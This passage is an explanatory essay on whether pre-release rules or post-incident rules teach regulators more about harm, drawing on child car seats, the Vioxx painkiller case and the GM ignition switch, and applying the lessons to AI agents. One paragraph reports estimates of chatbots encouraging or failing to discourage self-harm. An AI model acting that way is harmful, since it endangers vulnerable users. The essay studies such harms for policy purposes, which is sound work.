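# Safety rules set before deployment and rules tightened after incidents: which tells us more about harms from AI agents

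## How the two kinds of rule work and what counts as good information about harm

Governments regulate dangerous products in two ways. Rules set in advance, or *ex ante* regulation, are requirements that a product must meet before release. Rules tightened after incidents, or *ex post* regulation, are the duties, recalls, penalties and new laws that follow from harm in use. An incident is an event in which a product caused harm or breached a safety limit. American law regulates new prescription drugs mainly *ex ante*, by requiring the maker to get the regulator's permission before selling them. Most software has been regulated *ex post*, so a company releases its program and answers afterwards for whatever goes wrong.

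Legislators in the United States and Europe are now deciding how much of each kind of rule to apply to the most capable AI systems. Arguments over that choice are usually about cost and how much harm each kind prevents. But both kinds also produce knowledge, and what rule-makers know limits how good later rules can be. A test before release gives a result under controlled conditions, before anyone gets hurt. A recall or a lawsuit leaves a record of actual harm, though the record is often late and incomplete.

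Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, classify licensing and testing before deployment as preventive measures, and incident reporting as a responsive one. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, has elements of both, because a company that may have to pay damages later has a reason to take care now. They consider prevention most valuable when harm can't be undone, but it requires someone to predict that harm. Response lets society learn from events, but only after some people have been harmed. They expect a workable regime to combine the two.

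### From approval to lawsuits: the child car seat

Several arrangements lie between the two poles, and regulators have applied all of them to the child car seat.

Under prior approval, a regulator must approve a product before anyone may sell it. Europe regulates child car seats this way. Under the UN's *Regulation No. 129*, the maker applies for approval, a designated technical service runs the tests, and further checks follow on seats from the production line. According to *The R129 (i-Size) Standard*, a guide for parents by the seat maker Axkid, every new seat on sale in the European Union since September 2024 has had to meet this regulation, which includes a side-impact test.

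The United States relies on self-certification. The maker declares that its seat meets the federal standard, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, checks later. A seat needs no seal of approval, according to the crash-test laboratory Calspan, but the maker must be able to produce its test records at any time. So the rule applies before sale, but the check may come long after. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) treat which stage a rule targets and when someone checks compliance as separate choices for a regulator. For algorithms, they add a middle stage, after training and before deployment, when a regulator can inspect the finished system before it has harmed anyone.

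Compulsory reports come next. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* requires makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment to send the agency early warnings of possible defects. NHTSA can penalize breaches, and its *Laws & Regulations* page lists a $500,000 penalty against Diono, a seat maker, for a late recall and for breaking the early-warning rule.

A recall is the withdrawal or repair of a product already in use because of a safety defect. An American manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days after determining that a defect affects safety. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2015) with the manufacturer Graco gives the timeline of one late recall. In October 2012 the agency opened an investigation into harness buckles that stuck shut, after parents reported cutting the straps to free their children. It stepped up the inquiry in February 2013 and demanded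 a recall in January 2014. Graco declined, then reported a defect four weeks later. It eventually recalled more than four million convertible and booster seats and nearly two million infant seats. In March 2015 it admitted missing the five-day deadline and accepted a $10 million penalty, $7 million of which it could spend on safety work instead. Many of the buckles probably stayed in use, because on average only 40 percent of people with a recalled car seat get it fixed, compared with 75 percent for recalled light vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces $10 Million Civil Penalty* (2015).

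Liability comes last, when an injured family can sue. If the suit gets far enough, it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that courts can assign responsibility this way without any earlier agreement on how much risk is acceptable. An approval system, by contrast, depends on officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

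Real regimes mix these steps, and products move between them. Automated external defibrillators, portable devices that shock the heart back into rhythm, often reached the American market through a light review based on their similarity to older models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually knew of about 72,000 failure reports, and since 2005 manufacturers had carried out 111 recalls covering more than two million devices, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In February 2015, an FDA order took effect requiring full prior approval, even for models already on the market.

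The American car seat standard has a similar history. Until 2022 its only crash test simulated a frontal impact, although side impacts cause almost as many deaths and serious injuries among children as frontal ones. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Child Restraint Systems* (2022) added a side-impact test, which the agency had designed from records of how children died in real crashes. The agency had proposed the test in January 2014 and gave makers until June 2025 to comply; it later proposed to move that date to December 2026. The agency estimated that seats already prevented 42 percent of deaths among children under four in side crashes without the test, compared with 53 percent in frontal ones. It based that estimate on fifteen years of fatal accidents, since certification gave no information about how well a seat protected a child in a side impact.

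### Six questions to ask of any regime

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who files the reports, who receives them and what happens afterwards. These dimensions describe how a system works. Six other questions are better for judging what people learned from it and how far to trust those lessons.

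1. Which harms could the regime detect? The old car seat standard could reveal nothing about side impacts. Tests before release cover the failures that someone anticipated, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe of AI. Reports from use have no such limit: *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends them partly because regulators need not specify in advance which harms they are looking for.
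2. How long did detection take? Almost sixteen months passed between NHTSA's first investigation of the Graco buckles and the company's defect report, and the complaints had started earlier.
3. Was there an exposure count, meaning a figure for how much people used the product? Autoblog (2015) put the complaints about the Graco seats at over 6,100. Against some six million recalled seats, that is roughly one complaint per thousand seats. The number of journeys, or of emergencies in which a parent had to release the buckle fast, remains unknown.
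4. Did anyone establish the cause? Autoblog also links the buckles to at least one death, that of a two-year-old whom rescuers could not get out of a burning car. Working out how much a stuck buckle contributed, when the car was on fire, takes an investigation. A complaint form cannot settle it.
5. Did anyone independent check? Graco and NHTSA disagreed for a time about whether a recall was necessary, and without the agency's own engineering analysis the maker's opinion would have been the only one.
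6. Who could see the result? NHTSA publishes its consent orders. Documents that a company hands over in discovery may stay under seal, so a court case can teach the parties a great deal and everyone else very little.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers often report that nothing went wrong. How much this proves depends on the number of trials, and a piece of arithmetic called the rule of three shows how much. Let *p* be the true chance of harm in a single trial. The chance that one trial passes without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A higher *p* makes a clean record less likely. To find the highest *p* that would still give a clean record one time in twenty, set

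$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

and take logarithms of both sides:

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If *n* trials show no harm, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits this rule to the statistician Hanley and recommends it for more than 30 trials, though even at 20 trials it gives an upper limit of 15 percent, close to the exact figure of 14 percent. He was criticizing surgeons who called keyhole operations safe because their own patients had not been harmed. He took published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, and calculated the highest rate of such harm consistent with each. The results ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

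Suppose engineers test a new model of kettle 3,000 times without a fault. The fault rate is then probably below 1 in 1,000. If customers boil it ten million times, the test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to about ten thousand faults. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a million would take three million clean trials. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the 3,000 trials would have had only a 3 percent chance of producing a fault, while ten million uses would produce about a hundred. For rare harms, experience after release therefore provides much more statistical evidence than testing, provided that someone records the faults.

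The bound is a worst case, so it is a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that planners who use it in later decisions to be cautious may make worse decisions. It recommends stating everything already known about the risk and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into those decisions.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 runs were 30 situations repeated 100 times each, and the situation always determined the outcome, the engineers would have only 30 independent trials and a bound of 10 percent. The rule further assumes that the trials resemble real use. The American car seat standard includes a check that an adult can quickly release the buckle after the crash test, yet the Graco buckles stuck in family cars. More runs on the test sled would not have revealed the problem if the sled left out whatever made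 the buckles stick.

### Why incident counts mislead

Information from use has its own weakness, which is that counts of reported harm are hard to interpret. Fifty reports of harm from one million uses suggest a rate of 1 in 20,000. But if people report only one harm in ten, there were 500 harms, and the rate is 1 in 2,000. Calculating a rate requires knowing the number of uses, and without some estimate of under-reporting, that rate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

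*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count of incidents combines: how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often a use leads to harm. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on the news. They record a fraction of the harm and favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow or diffuse ones.

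To test their method, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many times chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. The total rose from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number of conversations in which users sought such support tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from roughly 60 percent to 33 percent even though more people were affected, whereas the total alone would suggest that the chatbots were getting worse.

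The estimate is shaky because it applies figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot in the country. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in their inputs, they found only a 59 percent probability that use had grown while harm per use fell. The direction of a trend is still easier to defend than its level, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. A wave of press attention changes that bias because it affects how readily people report.

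Counts of harm also leave out near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. These are more common than accidents and can expose a hazard earlier. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect them, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely used system does so for AI.

### Why AI agents are a hard case

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) uses the term only for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and notes that such capabilities can arise unexpectedly. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a code terminal to take many steps towards a goal. An agent asked to fix a program might read the files, change them, run the tests and try again, without anyone approving each step. Curl and Rozenshtein describe how coding agents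 went from completing a programmer's lines of code to writing software with minimal human oversight.

Three features of these agents make their harms hard to foresee and the calculation above less reliable. The first is that their tasks are open-ended. A crash laboratory can imitate the common kinds of collision, but nobody can list everything that millions of users will ask an agent to do, or what it will meet on the way, so the trials may not resemble real use. The second is that agents are updated often. A car seat stays the same for years, while a developer can change an agent's model, instructions or tools at any time. Strictly speaking, *n* returns to zero after every such change. Some of the old evidence surely still applies, but how much is a matter of judgement.

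Thousands of instances of one model can act at once, all with the same flaws, so a situation that defeats one of them is likely to defeat the others. Because their failures are not independent, a long period without incidents may mean only that the situation has not come up yet. Six million identical buckles share a flaw too, but instances of a model can also send messages, spend money and alter files that other instances rely on.

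Some of this stays hidden even after release. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies that run agents often monitor their own systems but may not see effects further downstream. Evidence of a problem can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and application makers. Automated monitors miss many incidents even inside the cloud services that run generative AI. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people had reported 38.3 percent of the incidents there. There is also no agreement on how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one flaw that appears in a thousand separate deployments of the same model is one incident or many. The model's incident rate could differ a thousandfold depending on the answer.

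## Drug approval: what trials and later evidence showed about Vioxx

For nearly ninety years, American law has required more evidence before sale for new drugs than for almost any other product. Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, met the requirements and went on sale in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Few cases better show what testing before approval can miss and how people eventually find out.

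### How disasters led to prior approval

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 a Tennessee firm wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that children would swallow. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and sold the result as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and they recovered all of the 240 gallons except the six or so that had caused the deaths.

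A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's own history. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, credits the deaths with getting it passed. The 1938 Act required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before releasing it, and the FDA oversaw the evaluation. Until then the FDA had mostly confiscated bad drugs after they reached the shops, as *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes.

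The Act, however, let a company start selling a drug if the agency raised no objection within sixty days. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the sixty days each time. She did so partly because a doctor had written to a British journal about nerve damage in patients taking the drug. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. It injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States, where patients could get it only as samples from their doctors. Prior approval kept thalidomide off the American market, but the evidence against it came from countries where it was already on sale.

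Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval for a drug and had to show in well-controlled studies that the drug was effective as well as safe.

### What trials can detect before approval

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases before applying for approval. In phase 1, 20 to 100 mostly healthy volunteers take it so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign some 300 to 3,000 patients to receive either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. The groups then differ only by chance in age, smoking and other factors that affect health, so if one group does much worse, the drug is the likely cause. Phase 4 trials take place after approval.

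The rule of three shows that even a phase 3 trial with no cases of a side effect cannot rule it out if it is rare. Vioxx posed a different problem because older people with arthritis have heart attacks even without the drug, so a few heart attacks in a trial don't prove that the drug caused them. Researchers have to show that one group had more heart attacks than the other, which takes many patients or a long time.

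Some arithmetic shows how much. In a later three-year trial, patients on placebo had 0.78 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, and patients on Vioxx had 1.50. (One patient followed for one year makes a patient-year.) Suppose those rates held in a six-week trial with 500 people in each group. Each group would contribute

$$500 \times \frac{6}{52} \approx 58 \text{ patient-years},$$

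so the expected number of events would be 58 × 0.0078 ≈ 0.45 on placebo and 58 × 0.0150 ≈ 0.87 on Vioxx. Most such trials would record at most one event in each group, even though the drug nearly doubles the risk.

The osteoarthritis trials that Merck submitted to the FDA in 1998 lasted between six weeks and a year. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that eight early trials, with a total of 5,435 patients, showed similar rates of cardiovascular events on Vioxx, on placebo and on older painkillers. These results were reassuring but, given the numbers above, fairly weak evidence of safety.

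### From approval to withdrawal

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block only COX-2, and the FDA approved it in May 1999.

A large trial called VIGOR was already under way to test whether Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. It included 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. About half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and the others took naproxen. People who needed aspirin could not join. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results in November 2000, after a median follow-up of nine months. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious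 stomach or gut problems per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for those on naproxen. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients.

Bombardier and colleagues presented this difference as a lower risk on naproxen. That had some basis, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But to explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. Vioxx may instead have been causing heart attacks. COX-2 produces most of the body's prostacyclin, which discourages clotting, while COX-1 helps to produce a substance that encourages it, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 might make clots more likely. Chance could also have contributed, since the whole trial produced only about twenty heart attacks. Nobody in VIGOR took a placebo, so its results could not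 show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it.

Bombardier and colleagues also noted that 38 percent of the heart attacks occurred among the 4 percent of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of their medical history. Among the other patients, the difference in heart attacks between the drugs was not statistically significant. A doctor could conclude from this that Vioxx was safe for most people, or for anyone who added a daily aspirin. Merck told researchers in its other trials that participants could now take low-dose aspirin.

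In February 2001 the FDA took the matter to an advisory committee. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) recounts that Merck was then marketing Vioxx aggressively and had applied to sell it for rheumatoid arthritis too. Outside scientists urged the agency to request more safety trials. The FDA required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, and the new label did not appear until April 2002.

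Merck's existing trials might have shown sooner whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart problems. In November 2004 its chief executive told a Senate committee that the company's earlier randomized trials, taken together, had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between Vioxx and placebo. HCPLive's *Vioxx Adverse Events Data* compares that testimony with a later analysis by Joseph Ross and colleagues, who pooled the records of 20,152 participants in 30 placebo-controlled trials. On the data available by June 2001, patients on Vioxx had a 35 percent higher rate of death or clotting events, a result at the edge of statistical significance. By September 2004 the figure was 43 percent and the evidence was strong. The analysis does not directly contradict the testimony, because Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause and every clotting event that a trial doctor reported, confirmed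 or not. Still, anyone with access to all the records could have seen the warning by using this broader count.

The APPROVe trial, which ended the argument about Vioxx, tested whether the drug prevented new bowel polyps in people who had already had some removed. It began enrolling in February 2000, nine months after Vioxx was approved. The 2,586 participants took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo, for up to three years. Because they did not need a long-term painkiller, it was acceptable to give half of them a placebo for that long. A committee that did not know which treatment each participant was taking reviewed every suspected clotting event, and confirmed 46 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. Bresalier and colleagues calculated a relative risk of 1.92 (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial stopped about two months early, on 30 September 2004, on the advice of its safety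 board, and Merck announced the withdrawal of Vioxx that day. Kravitz (2006) wrote in *Author's Reply*, a contribution to a debate about drug advertising, that the results convinced everyone, Merck included.

Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, complained that the harm had come to light "only by happenstance". That is a little unfair, because the trial's plan included checks on heart events. But nobody had required a long placebo trial to measure heart risk, and Merck ran this one to test a possible new use for Vioxx.

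Merck maintained that the danger began only after 18 months of treatment. There were 22 events on Vioxx and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, and 24 and 6 afterwards. But Bresalier and colleagues chose this cutoff after seeing the data, and much of the later gap comes from a fall in the placebo group's rate, from 1.13 to 0.38 events per 100 patient-years. The Vioxx group's rate rose much less, from 1.33 to 1.71. The drug may well have been harmful earlier but caused too few events to show it. After at least a year of follow-up once patients had stopped treatment, the totals reached 76 events in the Vioxx group and 46 in the placebo group, according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*.

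### How many people Vioxx harmed

In 2005 researchers at the FDA and Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan, estimated that 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal, were linked to Vioxx. They compared 8,143 Californian patients who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with about 31,500 similar people who did not. The odds of these events were 1.59 times as high for current users of Vioxx as for users of celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug.

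The researchers calculated the national total separately, from 106.7 million American prescriptions and a typical rate of heart attacks. They assumed that a standard dose of Vioxx doubled that rate and a high dose multiplied it by five, as in Merck's two trials. The factor of five is the weakest input, because it comes from VIGOR, which recorded only two dozen heart attacks and compared Vioxx with naproxen. Using the ratios from the California records instead, about 1.5 for standard doses and 3.6 for high ones, would reduce the total to a little over half, which is still tens of thousands of people.

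*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a much larger figure, a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That is 80 million patients multiplied by the rate in APPROVe, 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. Patients in that trial took Vioxx for an average of 2.4 years. Most ordinary patients probably took it for much less time, so 1.3 million is almost certainly too high.

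### Why side-effect reports were not enough

The FDA also collects spontaneous reports from doctors and patients about side effects they suspect a drug caused. Companies must pass on the reports they receive, but for everyone else reporting is mostly voluntary. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions researchers found by other means. Across those studies, a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported.

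Such reports can still expose a drug that causes a rare and peculiar illness, since even a handful of cases would look odd. But a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis is unsurprising, so the doctor has little reason to blame the tablets. Even if someone sends in a report, it doesn't show how many people took the drug or how many of them would have had a heart attack anyway.

Medical records contain much of that missing information. Moslemzadeh and colleagues examined how early British family doctors' records could have revealed the danger. They found 3,218 Vioxx users with a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. One analysis compared these patients with 10,745 similar users who had no such event, and found that current users had an 18 percent higher risk than people who had stopped more than six months before. Another compared each patient's Vioxx use in the three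 months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. If Vioxx was harmful, patients should have been more likely to be taking it just before the event. This method, which cancels out anything about a person that stays the same, such as genes or sex, gave an 83 percent increase in risk.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeated the work using only data from the first years on the market. Comparing patients with their own past gave a clear warning after two years, which would have been May 2001, six months after the VIGOR paper. The other method took three years. The earlier result would also have helped with the question VIGOR left open, because it did not compare Vioxx with naproxen. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which drug and which illnesses to look at. A regulator that screened every new drug against every common illness would also get false alarms, and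 the same records produced two very different results, 18 percent and 83 percent. In 2001 a result like this would have been a strong reason to order a trial, but it probably would not have ended the dispute by itself, the way the placebo trial did.

### What company documents added

Thousands of patients sued Merck, and their lawyers obtained its files, including an internal memo from July 2000. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the VIGOR paper, discussed the memo in December 2005. Their *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. The true count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 in the comparison group, rather than 17 against 4. The FDA had made the full figures public in 2001, but the editors had assumed that the three cases came too late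 to be included in the paper. The memo showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication.

The three cases mattered because all were in patients who had no medical need for aspirin. Including them raised the count in that group from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. The corrected difference still falls just short of statistical significance, but the editors concluded that leaving the cases out had misleadingly made the danger look limited to high-risk patients.

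Merck also had a more serious analysis that the FDA had not seen. The company had been testing whether Vioxx slowed or prevented Alzheimer's disease. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found an internal memo of April 2001 in which a company statistician counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, about three times the risk. In July 2001 Merck gave the FDA a different count for the same two trials, 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and concluded that there was no specific increase in risk.

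Much of the difference came from which deaths Merck counted. The internal analysis followed patients in their assigned groups even after they stopped taking the tablets. For the larger trial, the submission to the FDA included only deaths during treatment or in the fourteen days after it. A patient who felt ill, stopped taking the drug and died a month later would therefore not be counted. Either method can be defensible, but a company that has used both and submits only the less alarming result leaves the regulator knowing less than the company does.

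The FDA noticed the excess deaths even in the milder figures and asked in December 2001 whether the trial's safety board knew of them. Merck replied that there was no such board and that the differences were most likely due to chance. The larger trial continued for about two more years, with 20 further deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Merck sent the FDA the fuller data in 2003, but without detailed analysis. The public learned of the April 2001 memo's findings only through the lawsuits.

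Kronmal had seen the files while working for a plaintiff's lawyer, which is a reason for some caution, but the 34 and the 12 are Merck's own numbers. KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* reports that Merck's lawyer called his conclusions allegations that the company had already rebutted in court. Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, had earlier denied on Merck's behalf that it acted improperly in developing or marketing the drug.

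The files also raised doubts about who had written the published papers. Merck employees often drafted papers and then recruited academics as first authors, according to HealthDay's *Vioxx Court Documents Show Minimized Mortality Risk*. Merck's lawyer replied that the academics had helped draft and review the papers that carried their names. Jeffrey Lisse, the first author on the ADVANTAGE trial, said that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and approached him once it was over. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which quotes him, adds that the published results left out some of the deaths. Journals and their readers could not have learned this from the papers, and it emerged through legal discovery only years after patients could have benefited from knowing.

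### New powers after 2007

Vioxx was an extreme case, but regulators often learn something important about a drug's safety after approving it. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, or 32 percent, the agency later issued a safety communication or its most prominent type of warning, or the maker withdrew the product for safety reasons. Only three were withdrawn. For the affected products, the first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. These events were more common among products the FDA approved close to its review deadline.

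These figures count only official actions, so they exclude harms that nobody has noticed. A new warning also doesn't mean that approval was a mistake, since many drugs are worth taking despite serious side effects. But the figures suggest that a third of approvals were based on an understanding of the risks that later needed significant correction.

Before 2007, the FDA relied mostly on companies' promises to run further studies, and it had to negotiate changes to a label. That year Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which let the agency order both. The FDA can demand a study after approval if there are signs of a serious risk. It can require an observational study only if side-effect reports and its own surveillance would not be enough, and a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough either. Under those terms, the agency could have made a good case for a trial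 after VIGOR. As Psaty and Kronmal note, the Act also requires companies to register their trials from phase 2 onwards and to submit the results to a public database. This makes it harder for companies to publish only the positive results.

The Act told the FDA to build this surveillance system, called Sentinel, which went into full operation in 2016. Insurers and health-care organizations keep their own records but store them in a common format. The FDA sends them a program that queries the records, each partner runs it, and the agency receives summary results instead of patients' files. Congress set a target of data on 100 million people. Because the records include people who took a drug and stayed well, the FDA can count how many people took it, which it can't do from spontaneous reports.

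It cannot assign anyone to a drug at random, though. People who take one painkiller may differ from those who take another, and insurance claims contain little information about smoking or about aspirin bought without a prescription. The Kaiser researchers had the same problem with Vioxx, so they interviewed 817 people by telephone to check whether such habits differed between users of different painkillers. They found no important differences.

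### What approval costs and what it produces

The main objection to demanding all this evidence is that patients have to wait for it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the supply of new drugs before and after the 1962 amendments. He found a steep fall and calculated that the overall loss to patients equaled a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending. In the same period, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many useful medicines reached British patients years before American ones, a gap that became known as the drug lag. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries during those years, so the amendments cannot explain the whole decline.

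The objection is also right that officials see more of the harm from approving a dangerous drug than from delaying a good one. Approving a dangerous drug leads to victims, lawsuits and Senate hearings, while the deaths of people waiting for a good one look like ordinary deaths from disease. An agency that learns mainly from its visible mistakes will tend to become too cautious. Yet Downing's finding about deadlines suggests that rushing decisions also causes harm, although drugs decided at the last minute may simply have been the difficult cases.

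Some scholars reply that counting drugs overlooks the evidence that approval produces. Eisenberg, in *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007), regards reliable information about what a drug does as a valuable innovation in itself. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial if the results might hurt its product or competitors can use them for free, but it will pay if it cannot sell the product otherwise. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter traces much of the modern clinical trial, including its division into phases, to the FDA's power to refuse approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which examines drug regulation as a possible model for AI, also counts the production of evidence among the system's main achievements.

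Vioxx supports this more than one might expect. Merck used the VIGOR results when it asked the FDA to extend the drug's approved uses, and APPROVe tested a use that would also have needed approval. Without a regulator to persuade, Merck would have had much less reason to run either trial, and the heart attacks Vioxx caused might have gone unnoticed for even longer among those with other causes. But the approval requirement produced evidence mainly on the questions Merck had to answer to get approval, which were about arthritis, stomach problems and polyps, with the heart data as a by-product. The AI Now Institute observes that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on sale.

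As a compromise, Kravitz favoured letting doctors prescribe a new drug but banning advertising it to the public for two years. Patients who needed the drug could get it, while fewer people would take it before researchers knew more. Hundreds of thousands of Americans received Vioxx after seeing it advertised on television. Under a two-year ban, those advertisements could not have started until May 2001, six months after the VIGOR paper but more than three years before APPROVe ended.

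## Car recalls: the General Motors ignition switch

Merck needed the FDA's permission to sell Vioxx, but an American carmaker can sell a new model without prior safety approval, so regulators have to learn about hidden faults from the people driving it. From 2002, General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch so loose that a driver's knee could turn off the engine, which also disabled the airbags. Complaints reached the road safety regulator, NHTSA, in 2003, and a police investigator linked the switch to the airbags' failure in early 2007, but GM did not recall the cars until 2014.

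### Standards, certification and recalls

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 authorized a new federal agency, the forerunner of NHTSA, to set safety standards for all new vehicles. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each new type of car before sale, after tests against written requirements. This independent check comes much earlier than in the United States, but it covers only what is in the requirements. GM's switch failed to meet one of the company's own limits, so European approval would have caught it only if the official requirements had included a similar limit.

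The 1966 Act also let the agency oversee recalls of defective cars. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) calls this power almost an afterthought and argues that the courts made it more important than the standards. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its standards between 1968 and 1978. In 1972, for example, a court sent back a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not described the crash-test dummies precisely enough. Judges also wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was practicable, which was hard to supply before carmakers had adopted it.

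Recalls were far easier to defend. In the 1970s, courts accepted that NHTSA could prove a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part, without establishing the cause or pointing to any accident. Congress encouraged the shift toward recalls in 1974 by strengthening the agency's recall powers and banning a device motorists hated, which stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up.

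In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, Coglianese (2013) told a Senate subcommittee that the dates do not fit this story. NHTSA suffered its main defeats in 1972, yet it issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than before. The number of rules later fell from 49 a year in the agency's first decade to 19 in its second, but by then it had written standards for most parts of a car, and its budget and public support had shrunk. Coglianese also found that NHTSA-initiated defect recalls fell after the 1972 defeats and rose only briefly after the agency's victories in recall cases.

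His figures make it hard to blame the courts for most of the decline in rule-making. Even so, NHTSA needs little evidence to force a recall, so it could have acted in the GM case long before anyone had explained why the airbags failed.

It is unclear whether recalls save many lives. Mashaw and Harfst cite an estimate that vehicle failures not caused by poor maintenance accounted for less than 1 percent of accidents in 2014. They also mention an econometric study in which recalls reduced accidents in the affected model by an average of 10 percent, but they consider the overall benefit unproven.

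### Early-warning reports

A recall depends on someone noticing a pattern of failures. Congress tried to speed this up with the TREAD Act of 2000, which it passed after fatal crashes in which Firestone tyres came apart, many of them on Ford Explorers. Under the rules that followed, each large carmaker must send NHTSA three kinds of information every quarter:

- counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports, sorted under 24 headings such as "steering" and "air bags";
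- the text of other reports of failures in the field, including those from the company's own employees, if they concern one of the headings;
- every claim or notice of a death or injury, whichever part it concerns.

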